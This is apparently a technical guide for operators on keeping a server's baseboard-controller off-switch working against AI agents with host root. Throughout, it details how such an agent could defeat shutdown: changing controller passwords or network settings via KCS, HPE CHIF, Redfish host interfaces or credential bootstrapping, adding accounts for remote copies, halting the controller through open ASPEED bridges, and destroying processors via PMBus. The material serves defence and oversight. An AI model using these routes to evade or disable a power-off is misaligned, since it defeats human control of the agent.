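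If an operator runs 300 drills and none fails, the true failure rate could still be above zero, with a 95% upper bound of about 1%. If each command fails independently with probability p, the probability of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. At any higher failure rate, the operator would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

For a large number of trials with no failures, a quick way to calculate this bound is to divide three by the number of trials. The bound rises if some drills fail:

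| Drill results | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Hosts left running at that rate after a command to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 100 | About 3% | About 30 |
| No failures in 300 | About 1% | About 10 |
| 1 failure in 300 | About 1.6% | About 16 |
| 2 failures in 300 | About 2.1% | About 21 |
| No failures in 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 1 |

With a 1% failure rate, the chance of stopping all 1,000 hosts with one command each is only about 1 in 23,000. The script should therefore list every host that it hasn't confirmed as off, so that staff know where to cut the power by other means. Retrying will help if a controller was busy, but not if the password is wrong.

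These calculations assume the trials are independent, and drills often aren't. If 300 hosts share one management switch and the operator tests them all in an afternoon, the drills amount to a single test of the switch. Repeating a drill 30 times on each of ten hosts reveals a lot about those ten controllers but little about the rest of the fleet. It is better to choose hosts at random and spread the drills across server models, firmware versions, switches and times of day.

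Testing a small sample of hosts can reveal a widespread fault. If 17% of controllers in a large fleet don't work, as at Wikimedia, testing 17 randomly chosen hosts gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one. Once staff find such a fault, they should check every host for it.

Operators should also occasionally force off a whole group of hosts at once, with monitoring running as usual. Testing one host at a time won't reveal a script that opens too many sessions or a management network that slows down under load.

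### Drills and adversaries

Drills measure ordinary faults. Their results are a reasonable guide at level (a), where the agent can't reach the controller, provided the conditions in an incident resemble those in the drill. They are a poor guide at level (b) if the connections from the host to the controller are open. An agent with host root could leave the controller's password alone through hundreds of successful drills, then change it just before doing something the operator would want to stop. The off-switch could then fail on every host the agent had reached.

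More drills of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. The operator would need a different test, in which a trusted tester starts with host root on a spare server and tries to stop a colleague from turning it off. This test would cover only the methods the tester thinks of, so a successful power-off should not be counted as another independent trial in the drill statistics.

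## Management channels from the host to its controller

An agent with host root may not need a software flaw to interfere with the off-switch, because it can use the in-band channels that manufacturers built for administrators. Administrators use these channels, for example, to set up a new server's controller before it has a network address. DMTF's *Redfish Local Host Authentication Security Options WIP* (2020) notes that older interfaces let anyone with administrative rights on the host manage the server without controller credentials. Many users relied on this and were reluctant to adopt Redfish because it required a login.

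The older interfaces are built on the assumption that whoever has root on the host is entitled to manage the whole server. That assumption fails for companies that rent out whole servers, because their customers have root. *To restrict IPMI commands*, an exchange on the OpenBMC mailing list, describes a provider that no longer trusted the host's software once a customer had the server. The provider wanted the controller to accept only approved commands from the host, while keeping full access for itself over its management network. An operator who runs AI agents needs the same arrangement.

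The controller has to enforce these restrictions itself. Moore recommends disabling KCS and blocking the host's drivers for IPMI and for HPE's controllers. Blocking the drivers is worth doing, but an agent with host root can load them again.

### KCS

KCS works through a few registers on the motherboard. Software on the host writes an IPMI command into them byte by byte, and the controller reads the command and replies the same way. Operating systems commonly use KCS to read temperatures and fan speeds, set the controller's network address and reset the watchdog timer.

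Users who send IPMI commands over a network normally log in to an account with a privilege level, such as User, Operator or Administrator. The controller compares this level with the minimum for each command. KCS has no login, so the firmware has to assign a level itself. OpenBMC's code assigns Administrator to every channel without login sessions, and a comment beside that line reads "there is not a way to configure this". Moore reports that root on the host can therefore set the names, passwords and access rights of controller accounts.

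An agent with these rights could interfere with a power-off in several ways:

- **Accounts:** Besides changing the operator's password, the agent could add an account for a copy of itself elsewhere, which would work if the copy can reach the controller over a network.
- **Network settings:** If the agent changed the controller's address, the operator's commands would go unanswered. Moore also describes an IPMI command that switches the controller between its own network port and one it shares with the host. Dell, Lenovo and Cisco require Administrator rights for this command, while Huawei requires only Operator. Switching to the shared port could take the controller off the management network and expose it on the host's network.
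- **Power settings:** The agent could change the power-restore policy or set a watchdog to restart the host. This wouldn't block a ForceOff, but could undo it later.
- **Firmware:** Some controllers accept new firmware over KCS. If the agent could install firmware of its own, it would reach level (c).

At level (a), the agent normally cannot reach KCS. However, administrators sometimes give a container access to all of the host's devices so that it can use specialised hardware, and those devices may include the IPMI device. An agent with root inside such a container could then send commands over KCS, so its container should receive only the devices it needs.

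### HPE's host mailbox

HPE's controllers have their own channel for host software, called CHIF, which HPE's management tools can use to configure iLO from the host. According to Moore, a program with root access on the host can manage iLO 4 through CHIF without a controller password or session token. The controller grants access because the request came from the host, a mechanism named "AutoLogin" in its firmware.

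Moore found that CHIF gives full administrative access to Redfish, which makes it at least as serious a problem for the off-switch as KCS. An agent could change accounts, network settings and power settings with the same requests an operator would use. But the evidence comes from iLO 4, an old generation, and newer ones may behave differently.

On iLO 5 and iLO 6, administrators can make host tools log in by turning on the Require Host Authentication setting. They should check this setting on every server, since a new server may have it off. After turning it on, they should run an HPE configuration tool on the host without a password and confirm that iLO rejects it.

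### The Redfish host interface

The Redfish host interface lets software on the host send Redfish requests to the controller over a network link inside the server. The interface is optional, but where manufacturers include it, DMTF's *Redfish Host Interface Specification* (2023) requires the same login and permission checks as on the external network. This is safer than KCS because an agent with root on the host doesn't automatically get administrator rights on the controller.

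DMTF requires any password that works on the controller's external interface to work from the host as well. An agent that steals the operator's password can therefore log in to its own host's controller over the internal link between the two, even if a firewall blocks every route to the management network. The firewall also can't stop the agent from guessing passwords over this link.

DMTF also allows manufacturers to offer a mode called AuthNone, in which host software needs no login. An administrator can turn this mode off or choose which role it grants. It should be off on any host that runs an agent. If a monitoring tool depends on it, a read-only role is the least dangerous choice.

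The link often looks to the operating system like a USB network card. Moore notes that it typically uses an address beginning with 169.254 and doesn't pass through a network switch. Filtering at the switch therefore has no effect on it.

The link can also matter at level (a), where the agent doesn't have host root. An ordinary program can usually open a network connection without root, and so can a container that shares the host's network. The agent would still need a password, but a factory default or a leaked one might work. A firewall on the host can block these connections at level (a), but at level (b) the agent could remove the rule, so the operator should turn the link off at the controller.

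In one of DMTF's example designs, the host reaches its controller through a network card connected to the management network. This creates a larger risk because, without further filtering, an agent with root on the host could also try to log in to other servers' controllers. The more common USB link should reach only the host's own controller, but DMTF's specification doesn't cover routing beyond that controller. Operators should test whether the host can reach other controllers through its own.

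### Temporary accounts for host software

A new server's software may need to use Redfish before anyone has given it a password. DMTF's solution, introduced in 2020, is credential bootstrapping. Manufacturers may choose whether to support it. It works as follows:

1. Software on the host asks the controller for a temporary account, using an IPMI command over a local channel such as KCS.
2. The controller creates the account and returns a new username and a random password.
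3. The software logs in over the Redfish host interface.
4. DMTF recommends that the software then create a permanent account and delete the temporary one.

DMTF warns that anyone with root or administrative access to the host can use this process. The temporary account works only on the host interface, and the controller deletes it whenever the host or the controller's Redfish service resets. The controller turns bootstrapping off after issuing an account, unless the software requests that it stay on.

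A permanent account on the controller can work over the external network and remains after a forced power-off of the host. If an agent created one before the power-off, a copy of the agent running elsewhere could still log in. After powering off the host, the operator should compare the controller's accounts with a saved list and delete any that nobody recognises.

Administrators can turn off bootstrapping with two Redfish settings. "Enabled" controls whether it is available now, and "EnableAfterReset" controls whether it comes back after a reset. Both should be off, since an agent with host root could otherwise restart the host to turn bootstrapping back on. Administrators can also limit the role that temporary accounts receive. Blocking the IPMI commands has the same effect as turning bootstrapping off, because the controller must reject these commands on any other channel.

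Bootstrapping also has a legitimate use each time the server starts. NVIDIA has contributed code that lets the host's boot firmware request an account and includes a function to notify the service when the server is about to leave its "safe environment". If the boot firmware closes the route before the operating system loads, the route should already be closed to an agent with host root. This depends on how the manufacturer uses the code, so operators should test it on each server model.

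Servers with older firmware may use an earlier method, which DMTF has deprecated. The controller passes temporary passwords to the host in firmware variables, which the operating system can read. The default account names are HostAutoFW and HostAutoOS, so an operator who finds either has reason to check whether this method is still enabled.

### Settings for OpenBMC and Intel servers

OpenBMC can filter the commands a host sends over KCS. When an administrator turns on restricted mode, the controller accepts only IPMI commands on an approved list and returns an "insufficient privilege" error for other commands it supports. The filter applies only to the channel from the host, so an operator can still send any command they have permission to use over the management network. Moore notes that the filter is opt-in, so a server without it enabled may treat every KCS command as coming from an administrator.

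The approved list may still include commands that matter to the off-switch. OpenBMC's record of changes to the list includes one titled "Implement chassis set power restore policy", which suggests that a filtered host may still be able to change what happens when mains power returns. Manufacturers can also replace the filter with their own (Mauery, *IPMI Restriction Mode*), so two servers running OpenBMC may refuse different commands.

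Intel's version of the filter also checks whether the host has finished starting. The tests in Mauery's *Create an OEM Intel IPMI whitelist filter* include a KCS command that the controller accepts before the host's boot checks finish and refuses afterwards. This lets the boot firmware configure the server without giving the operating system the same rights. An agent with host root can restart the host, but would have to alter the boot firmware to send such commands before the checks finish.

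On an earlier generation of Intel servers, administrators choose between three policies. Intel's *What is the Meaning of the Keyboard Controller Style (KCS) Policy Message* describes them:

- Allow All permits normal IPMI communication and is intended for setting up the server.
- Restricted permits only a limited set of commands.
- Deny All blocks IPMI commands over KCS but doesn't affect logins over the network.

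Deny All is the strongest KCS Policy Control setting for a host that runs an agent. According to Intel's *Changing the KCS Policy Control back to Allow all*, undoing it requires an authenticated out-of-band session, so root access on the host alone should not be enough.

The other modes need testing. OpenBMC's *ipmi-whitelist:Allow set securitymode cmd from KCS* changed Intel's filter to let the host send the command that sets the security mode, so that the host could move to a stricter mode in which KCS is disabled. An operator should check that the host can't use the same command to return to a looser mode.

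openUBMC, another open-source project for controller firmware, has a simpler switch. openUBMC's *ipmcset -t user -d osadminprivilege* lets an administrator stop the host from executing commands that only administrators may use. Operators should check whether lower-privilege commands can still change power settings.

### Settings for Lenovo servers

Moore reports that Lenovo's controllers let administrators set the privilege level for KCS. Lenovo also lets them disable IPMI over KCS entirely, which is safer for an agent's host. Lenovo's *IPMI over Keyboard Controller Style (KCS) Access* lists three settings for the newer XCC3 controllers: enabled, disabled, and disabled with temporary access on demand. The edition for an older generation lists only on and off.

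The on-demand setting opens KCS for a few minutes while some Lenovo tools update firmware. An agent with host root could use the channel during that time, and might be able to run the tools itself. It is safer to disable KCS completely and remove the agent's jobs before enabling it for an update. Any change takes effect only after the operator restarts the controller, so the displayed setting may not be active yet.

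XCC3 also has a setting that stops temporary Redfish accounts from changing user accounts or login settings, restoring factory defaults, or backing up or restoring the controller's configuration. Lenovo's list of blocked actions doesn't include changing network settings, changing power settings or updating firmware, so this setting alone doesn't protect the off-switch. It can't change the rights of existing accounts, so the operator should turn it on before any host software requests one.

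### Settings for Dell servers

Dell's *iDRAC9 Security Configuration Guide* (2024) states that host administrators can change iDRAC's configuration without an iDRAC account by using local RACADM, Dell's tool for configuring iDRAC from the host. Someone who can press F2 as the server starts can do the same through a setup menu. Local RACADM was already on by default in an earlier generation, according to Dell's *Enabling or disabling remote RACADM*.

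iDRAC9 has one switch to block changes through local RACADM and another to block them through the setup menu. Both leave the settings readable from the host. Dell's documentation for the newer iDRAC10 also covers blocking changes from the host, as well as a separate setting for the network link between host and controller, called OS to iDRAC Pass-through. Operators should turn that link off unless they need it.

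iDRAC9's options for disabling local configuration are easy to misread. *Disabling Access to Modify iDRAC Configuration Settings during POST* (2023), a question on Dell's forum, describes an operator who set both "Disable the iDRAC Local Configuration" options to "Disabled" and could still change every setting at startup. This was probably because setting a "Disable" option to "Disabled" leaves local configuration on.

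System Lockdown Mode offers broader protection by blocking configuration and firmware changes through any interface. According to *iDRAC*, a Dell support article about iDRAC9, turning the server on or off and resetting it still work in this mode, so lockdown doesn't block a ForceOff. The mode requires an Enterprise or Datacenter licence, and an administrator has to turn it on.

Lockdown is not enough by itself, because Dell lists RACADM and the F2 menu among the ways to turn it off. If local RACADM can still change the configuration, an agent with host root may be able to lift lockdown and then change the operator's password. The operator should block local configuration through both RACADM and the F2 menu before turning on lockdown, because lockdown prevents further changes to the settings.

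It is less clear whether host root can reverse the local switches. For the much older iDRAC6, Dell's *Configuring Security Features* says that administrators can set the restrictions from the host but can remove them only out of band. Operators should check whether newer models behave the same way.

After the operator powers off the host during an incident, lockdown may also stop them from changing the controller's password or making the host start in its setup menu. The emergency procedure should specify who can disable lockdown, and the operator should do so only after confirming that the host is off.

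### Comparing the settings

| Setting | What it blocks | Usual starting state | Can host root reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBMC restricted mode | KCS commands outside an approved list | Off | Possibly, if the approved list includes the command that changes the mode |
| Intel Deny All | All IPMI commands over KCS | Allow All while setting up the server | Not without a login over the network |
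| Lenovo KCS disabled | All IPMI commands over KCS | Check each server | Not over KCS, but test other host channels |
| Dell local-configuration switches | Changes through local RACADM and the setup menu | Changes allowed | Not on iDRAC6; test newer models |
| Dell lockdown | Configuration changes and firmware updates | Off | Possibly, if local RACADM can still make changes |
| HPE Require Host Authentication | Use of host tools without a password | Check each server | Test with host root and no iLO password |
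| Redfish bootstrapping off | New temporary accounts | Depends on the manufacturer | Yes, if a restart turns it back on |

An agent may also be able to use one open channel to undo the restrictions on another. If KCS is off but the Redfish host interface accepts requests without a login, for example, the agent may be able to turn KCS back on through Redfish. The operator therefore has to find and restrict every channel before relying on any of these settings.

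### What may stop working

Closing the channels can break tools that run on the host. Intel warns that Deny All will affect server management software on the host and that Restricted mode may. Dell says that Server Administrator, iDRAC Service Module and ipmitool can't configure iDRAC once the operator blocks local changes. On Lenovo servers, the XClarity Essentials tools need KCS, so administrators have to enable it before running them and disable it afterwards.

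Operators can often replace these tools with Redfish requests over the management network. This works for most sensor readings, inventory and firmware updates, but it adds traffic to controllers that may already respond slowly. The monitoring system also needs a controller login. A read-only account is enough for sensors, and an agent that steals it can do less damage.

Before closing KCS, the operator should turn off the watchdog timer or confirm that software on the host doesn't reset it through KCS. If it does, closing the channel will stop the resets while the timer keeps running, and the controller may then restart a healthy host.

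Losing the local tools is usually acceptable on a host that runs agents, because the operator can still collect most of the same information another way. On a test server with no agent and no valuable data, the operator may prefer to leave the tools working.

### Checking one server

An operator whose server has OpenBMC, a KCS channel and an internal USB network link should test it before any agent runs there. If an agent has already had root on the host, it may have added accounts or settings to the controller, and a saved copy of the configuration would include them.

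To list the channels, the operator first checks the host for an IPMI device and a network card with an address beginning with 169.254. The host's hardware inventory may also contain a "Type 42" record, which software can use to find DMTF's Redfish host interface. The operator then logs in to the controller over the management network and reads the controller's list of host interfaces. Both checks are necessary because a channel may exist even if the host hasn't loaded a driver for it.

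**Testing the open channel.** Before changing any settings, the operator creates a spare account on the controller with no access rights. A trusted tester with host root then renames it over KCS. If this works, the request is valid and reaches the controller. Without this step, a failure after the change might only mean a typing mistake or a missing driver.

To apply the settings, the operator saves the controller's configuration, turns off any watchdog that relies on KCS, and then enables restricted mode. They turn off credential bootstrapping, prevent a reset from turning it back on, and disable the internal network link. Finally, they restart the controller and the host to check that the settings persist.

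**Repeating the tests from the host.** The tester tries the following, still with host root:

| Test from the host | Result that passes | What to check on the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the spare account over KCS | "Insufficient privilege" | The name is unchanged and the log contains a refusal |
| Change the power-restore policy over KCS | "Insufficient privilege" | The policy matches the saved copy |
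| Request a temporary Redfish account | Refusal | There is no new account |
| Turn off restricted mode over KCS | Refusal | Restricted mode is still on |
| Open the controller's login page over the internal link | No connection | The link is still off |
| Connect to another server's controller | No connection | The other controller has no record of an attempt |

The exact error matters because a command can fail for reasons other than the filter. OpenBMC's code returns "insufficient privilege" when the filter blocks a command that the controller supports. "Invalid command" means that the controller doesn't recognise the command, so it isn't evidence either way about whether the filter protects the accounts. A timeout may only mean that the driver isn't working.

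When the filter refuses a command, the controller's log records "Net function not allowlisted" and the numbers that identify the command. The operator should look for this entry at the time of each refused KCS request. If the host reports an error but the log has no entry, the request may never have reached the filter. The operator should read the log over the management network, because software on the host could show a false copy.

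The power-restore test may fail because OpenBMC's approved list could allow changes to the power-restore policy. If the test fails, the safer option is to disable KCS completely, where the firmware allows it. Otherwise, the operator can keep restricted mode on and check the policy after every forced power-off.

On a Dell server, the tester would instead try to change a harmless iDRAC setting with local RACADM and then try to turn off lockdown. On a Lenovo server with KCS disabled, even a request for a temperature reading should fail. In both cases, the tester should also make the same request before the operator applies the settings, and the operator should confirm the result from the controller.

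The last test is to send a ForceOff over the management network and check the power reading at the rack. The operator may have blocked their own access while closing the host's, and it is better to find this out before an agent is running. They should repeat all the tests after each controller firmware update, factory reset or motherboard replacement, since any of these may restore the original settings.

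## Hardware bridges, shared buses and firmware updates from the host

Closing KCS and the other management channels stops the host from sending commands to the controller. On some servers, however, software on the host can still write directly into the controller's memory, replace its firmware or change the host processors' voltage. The controller's passwords and privilege levels don't prevent this, because the requests bypass its account system.

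### Direct access to the controller's memory

Many controllers are built around a chip from ASPEED. Two ASPEED models, the AST2400 and AST2500, contain circuits called bridges that connect the controller's internal bus to buses the host uses. (A bus is a set of shared wires that carries data between components.) The internal bus leads to the controller's memory, its hardware settings and the flash chip that stores its firmware. If a bridge is open, a program with root access on the host can read and change all of these.

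Andrew Jeffery, Benjamin Herrenschmidt, Jeremy Kerr, Russell Currey and Stewart Smith found that common firmware left the bridges open. The original disclosure, *CVE-2019-6260* (2019), gives the flaw the nickname "Pantsdown". Four routes into the controller are open when the chip first receives power:

- **The LPC bus** connects the host's processors to slower support chips. The obvious setting for closing this bridge blocks writing but still allows reading. Blocking both also stops the host from configuring some serial ports and wake-up functions.
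- **The graphics connection** exists because the controller's chip also acts as the server's basic graphics card. The host can use this connection to reach the rest of the controller's memory.
- **A copying engine** moves data between the host and the controller. ASPEED's standard startup code restricted it to graphics memory on the AST2500 but not on the AST2400.
- **A debug serial port** is out of the host's reach, but someone on the network could use it if the operator has connected it to a device that makes serial ports available remotely.

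ASPEED included the bridges so that engineers could recover a controller during firmware development, and so that a host could run the hardware of a controller that had no firmware. Some server designs depend on the bridges, so OpenBMC didn't close them everywhere and instead let the people who maintain its code for each server model opt in to closing them.

An agent with host root and an open bridge could reach level (c) without using any of the channels in the previous section. It could install altered firmware, or replace the administrator's password in the controller's running memory. It could also stop the controller's processor, which would then stay stopped until somebody cut the mains power. The host would keep running and the operator's ForceOff command would get no response, but cutting the mains to restart the controller would also stop the host.

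Even if firmware closes the bridges, they may reopen when the controller restarts. One type of restart returns the chip to its original state, which leaves the bridges open until the firmware closes them again. The host can usually trigger a restart with an IPMI command. The disclosure rates this risk as low because firmware is unlikely to use that type of restart, and it recommends a more limited reset that avoids the problem.

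### Checking a particular board

The operator should first identify the controller's chip from the server's documentation or the markings on the board. The server's age is a poor guide, since affected chips shipped for years after the disclosure, according to Moore.

ASPEED's later AST2600 supports Secure Boot, which checks the controller's firmware before running it. This makes it harder for an agent to install altered firmware that survives a restart, but it doesn't check what happens to memory afterwards. The 2019 disclosure covers only the two older chips, and no other hardware had been investigated, so it doesn't show that the AST2600's bridges are closed. Operators should test boards with the AST2600 too.

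The next step is to look for the manufacturer's advisory. SecurityWeek lists Supermicro, IBM, HP and Gigabyte among the companies that published one at the time. Supermicro's *Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Security Vulnerabilities* includes a product table where an operator can look up a board.

A server can have the newest public firmware and still have open bridges. For Eclypsium's *Quanta Servers (Still) Vulnerable to Pantsdown*, researchers bought a QuantaGrid D52B server and installed the latest firmware from the website of its manufacturer, Quanta Cloud Technology (QCT). That firmware dated from April 2019, three months after the disclosure, and the bridges were still open. With root on the host, the researchers used a bridge to run their own code on the controller. They told QCT in October 2021. QCT (2022) announced the following May that it had closed the interfaces on ASPEED's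 advice, but customers had to ask for the new firmware.

Testing the board itself gives the most direct evidence of whether a bridge is open. The people who disclosed the flaw later published a tool that checks which bridges respond. It needs root on the host, so a trusted tester should run it on a spare server of the same model, with the same firmware and no agent. The tester should try both reading and writing, then repeat the test after restarting the controller and after each firmware update. If a bridge is open and the manufacturer has no fix, the operator should not rely on that server's controller to stop an agent that might gain host root.

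### How Cloudflare dealt with it

Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company, found the same flaws in part of its own fleet. Chamorro and Weekly explain in *Cloudflare’s approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities* that a trusted vendor warned the company about its QuantaGrid D52B servers. Staff asked Quanta whether the firmware they were running had the fix. Some versions did and others didn't, so Cloudflare tested a patch and installed it on the affected controllers. It also asked its other manufacturers to check their firmware.

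Cloudflare already limited which applications on a host could contact the controller. This helps against an ordinary program, but if software on the host enforces the limit, an agent with host root could remove it. The patch matters more because it closes the bridges from the controller's side.

The company also records controller logins, power changes and firmware updates, and it found no malicious activity. These logs are good evidence about the normal management channels but weaker evidence about the bridges, because a program that uses a bridge doesn't log in or open a session, and it may be able to alter the log. An operator who finds an open bridge on a host where an agent had root should treat the controller as suspect even if its log looks normal.

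### Damaging processors through a shared bus

A server's voltage regulator supplies its processors with a low, carefully controlled voltage. Many servers let other components adjust the regulator through the Power Management Bus (PMBus), for example to fine-tune performance. Chen and Oswald (2023) showed in *PMFault* that host software could use this connection to cause errors in a processor's calculations or destroy the processor.

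The attacker needed root on the host but not a controller password or physical access. On the main test board, a Supermicro X11SSL-CF, the regulator shared a bus with the controller by default. The researchers could reach the regulator by installing altered controller firmware from the host, or by using a standard IPMI function that passes messages to devices on the bus. Because the second method leaves the firmware unchanged, a firmware signature check would not have stopped it.

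| Board | Controller chip | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro X11SSL-CF | AST2400 | Low voltage caused calculation errors; high voltage destroyed two processors |
| Supermicro X11SPG-TF and X11SSE-F | Not stated | Low voltage crashed both servers; the researchers didn't try high voltage because the servers were not theirs |
| ASRock E3C246D4I-2T | AST2500 | Host software turned off the regulator and crashed the server |
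| Supermicro X12DPi-NT6 | AST2600 | The attacks didn't work |

In the low-voltage experiments, the researchers targeted an SGX enclave, a protected area that Intel designed to keep secrets even from someone with root access. They ran 253 tests in about nine hours, and 66 of them produced an error that let them recover a secret encryption key.

The high-voltage experiment took only a few seconds. The regulator briefly supplied about 2.84 volts to a processor with a specified maximum of 1.52. After two such pulses, the server would no longer start. The researchers destroyed a second processor of the same model in the same way, then stopped "for environmental and financial reasons".

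Two processors of one model are a small sample, but enough to show that permanent damage is possible. Chen and Oswald believe that all of Supermicro's 11th-generation servers are affected. They didn't test AI accelerators, the most expensive parts of an AI server, so it is unclear whether an agent could destroy those in the same way. Intel examined its own server boards and reported that they were not vulnerable.

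Host root may therefore be enough to destroy a machine as well as to keep it running. An agent that destroyed its own host would stop running there, but a copy elsewhere could carry on. An agent could also cause damage by accident while adjusting hardware settings it didn't understand. An off-switch can shorten the time an agent has to cause damage but can't reverse the damage, which is another reason to send ForceOff immediately at level (b). Operators should also keep backups and recovery tools on other machines.

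If an administrator had sent the crashed ASRock server a remote power-cycle command, it would have restarted endlessly, and the researchers had to remove its power physically to recover it. A host that stops unexpectedly is therefore not necessarily broken, and may run normally once its power has been cut and restored. If an agent had root on the host, the operator should cut the mains power and investigate before trying to revive it.

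Supermicro had fixed the problem on the X12DPi-NT6 before Chen and Oswald reported it. That board's controller checks signatures on new firmware and filters messages to the regulator, and the host's processors have no direct connection to the regulator's bus. For older boards, Chen and Oswald published PMBusDetect, a tool that looks for a regulator the host can reach. Some boards have jumpers (small connectors that staff can move by hand) that disconnect the regulator from the bus. Their preferred long-term remedy is a regulator with a voltage limit built into its hardware, because software can't raise such a limit.

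Disabling KCS blocks one way of reaching the regulator, but on both the X11SSL-CF and the ASRock board, the host's processors also had their own connection to the bus. Operators should therefore run the detection tool again after disabling KCS.

### Firmware updates from the host

Administrators often update a controller from the host because they already have tools there for updating everything else. Some controllers accept these updates from anyone with root on the host. On the X11SSL-CF, updating through the web page required a login, but updating over KCS did not.

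A signature check is meant to stop the controller from installing firmware that its manufacturer didn't approve. The manufacturer signs each firmware file with a secret key, and the controller checks the signature with the matching public key before installing the file. If the file has changed since the manufacturer signed it, the check fails and the controller should keep its existing firmware.

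For updates sent over an in-band channel with no login, Eclypsium describes this check as the only barrier between the host and arbitrary code on the controller. Some controllers don't perform it, and others have flaws that let malicious software get around it. The check has limits even when it works:

- A valid signature shows who made the firmware but not whether it is safe. Unless the controller also refuses old versions, an agent could install a genuine release with a known flaw.
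- The update program may have flaws of its own. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on CVE-2026-18849 describes one in the company's Power servers that let someone with administrator access to the controller run arbitrary code. An agent would need that access first.
- An open ASPEED bridge lets the host write to the firmware's flash chip directly, so the check never runs.

Even a harmless update is a problem if the agent can choose when it happens, because a controller may not respond to commands while it installs firmware. An agent that reinstalled the current, correctly signed version could make the off-switch unavailable for several minutes.

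Allowing updates only out-of-band avoids these problems as long as the bridges are closed. The operator has to log in to the controller, which the agent can't do without a password, and can stop the agent's jobs first. Any update attempt from the host is then a reason to investigate. The main drawback is that staff have to send large files over the management network and may have to replace their current tools. Cloudflare still allows what it calls secure in-band updates. This is reasonable where nobody expects the host's root user to be hostile, but it is harder to justify on an agent's host.

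The controller has to enforce this rule itself, as with the limits on KCS. A trusted tester should check this by trying to install the manufacturer's current, unmodified firmware from a spare host. An altered file would be a poor test because the controller might reject it for an invalid signature while still accepting genuine updates from the host.

### Lessons from rented servers

When a bare-metal rental ends, the cloud company gives another customer a machine on which the previous one had root. An operator who wants to reuse a host after an agent has had root on it faces much the same problem.

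In 2018, Eclypsium tested whether a change to a controller's firmware would survive this process at SoftLayer, IBM's cloud service. The researchers rented a Supermicro server, confirmed that its controller had the latest firmware and recorded its serial number. They changed one bit in a comment in one of the firmware's text files, a harmless change that was easy to recognise. They also added an administrator account to the controller before returning the server.

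The researchers then rented several more servers from a different customer account until they got the same machine again, which they identified by its serial number. IBM had removed the extra administrator account, but the altered firmware remained, and the controller's logs and root password were unchanged. Eclypsium called the weakness Cloudborne.

The experiment showed that a clean account list is poor evidence of clean firmware. An operator who reinstalled a host and deleted unfamiliar controller accounts after an incident could miss a similar firmware change. The experiment didn't show that anyone had used the weakness to attack a customer, and The Register's *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware* (2019) quotes IBM as saying it had found no sign of this.

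Eclypsium first told IBM about the problem in September 2018 and had still seen no fix on 16 February 2019. Nine days later, IBM (2019) announced that it would reinstall the factory firmware on every controller before giving the server to another customer, even if the controller reported that its firmware was up to date. It would also erase the controller's logs and create new passwords. IBM added that each customer's controllers were on a private network separate from those of other customers.

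SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component* reported that IBM rated the problem low severity. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, scored it 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium's rating is the better guide for an off-switch, because altered firmware could stop the BMC from powering off the host or make it falsely report that it had.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) goes further, with hardware that restricts the host while the customer is using it. *The components of the Nitro System* describes a security chip on the server's main board that works with a separate management card. The chip monitors attempts to write to firmware storage and to use the slower management buses, and it prevents the host's processors from updating firmware when a customer has the whole machine. It also sits on the fast connection between the host's processors and the baseboard management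 controller, where it can act as a firewall. When the server starts, the chip keeps the processors and the controller from running until the management card has checked their firmware.

AWS's design addresses all three kinds of access described above, because the chip sits between the host and the components an agent might try to reach. The management card can still stop the server. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the card controls a bare-metal host through the security chip and a private connection to the baseboard management controller. These descriptions come from AWS, and customers can't easily verify them. Operators can't add such a chip to an ordinary server, but they can ask a manufacturer or cloud company whether its servers have an equivalent.

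### Why a virtual machine helps

Running the agent in a virtual machine keeps all of these paths one step further away. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, decides which devices each one can see. A virtual machine normally gets a simulated graphics card, disk and network card, and has no access to the ASPEED bridges, the regulator's bus or the host's KCS channel. (Some hypervisors can simulate a controller as well, so finding an IPMI device inside a virtual machine doesn't prove that it is the real one.)

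The agent would have to escape from the virtual machine and gain root on the host before it could use the paths in this section. Eclypsium describes this as more complex than changing firmware on a bare-metal server, although the consequences could be worse if several customers share the machine. An escape takes the agent from level (a) to level (b), so an operator who detects one should force the host off immediately.

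The strength of this barrier depends on the hypervisor. AWS's hypervisor is small, with no networking, general-purpose file system or way for anyone to log in, so an agent has less to exploit and would find few tools if it did break in. A general-purpose hypervisor running on a full operating system gives an agent more to attack. A container is a weaker barrier still, because a flaw in the kernel it shares with the host may directly give an agent root access to the host.

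### When device passthrough weakens the barrier

Many AI workloads need a graphics processing unit (GPU), and simulated hardware is too slow for them. Operators can instead use device passthrough, which gives a virtual machine direct control of a physical device. An agent in that virtual machine still doesn't have root on the host, but it can send commands to real hardware, and the risk depends on the device.

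Some devices give direct access to the controller, and an operator should never pass them through to an agent. They include the controller's graphics device, which may contain an open bridge, the host's IPMI device, and the internal USB network link. The USB link is easy to include by mistake, because passing through a whole USB adapter also passes through everything connected to it.

A GPU or network card offers a less direct route for an attack on the controller. Moore notes that these cards can share a management bus with the controller, and that the controller requests a description from each device without authenticating the reply. He also found errors in how controllers process those replies. An agent that altered a card's firmware might therefore be able to attack the controller from the card without gaining host root. Chen and Oswald note that a compromised expansion card could also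 send commands to the voltage regulator if the two share a bus. On the X11SSL-CF, a jumper separates the two by default.

Both attacks require the agent to take over the card's firmware first, so passing through a GPU doesn't by itself put the agent at level (b). Operators can reduce the risk by choosing cards that accept only signed firmware and by preventing the virtual machine from updating it. Operators can also split some cards into virtual functions and give each one to a different virtual machine, as AWS does with its own network and storage cards. This is usually safer than handing over the entire card, because the host keeps control of the card as a whole.

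Passthrough creates another risk because devices can read and write memory without going through the processor. A hardware unit called the IOMMU should restrict each device to the memory of the virtual machine that uses it. If the IOMMU is off or misconfigured, an agent could use the device to change the host's memory and gain host root. Operators should confirm that the IOMMU is on before passing through any device, and recheck the list of assigned devices whenever they add a card or change the virtual machine's settings.

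## Protecting the management network and its credentials

After the operator closes the host's channels to its controller, the management network is still a route to the controller, one that the operator needs and the agent must not have. An agent with access to this route and a working password can go straight from level (a) to level (c) without host root. Operators therefore have to keep agents away from both the network and the passwords, without making either so hard to use that nobody can stop a host in an emergency.

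### Dedicated and shared ports

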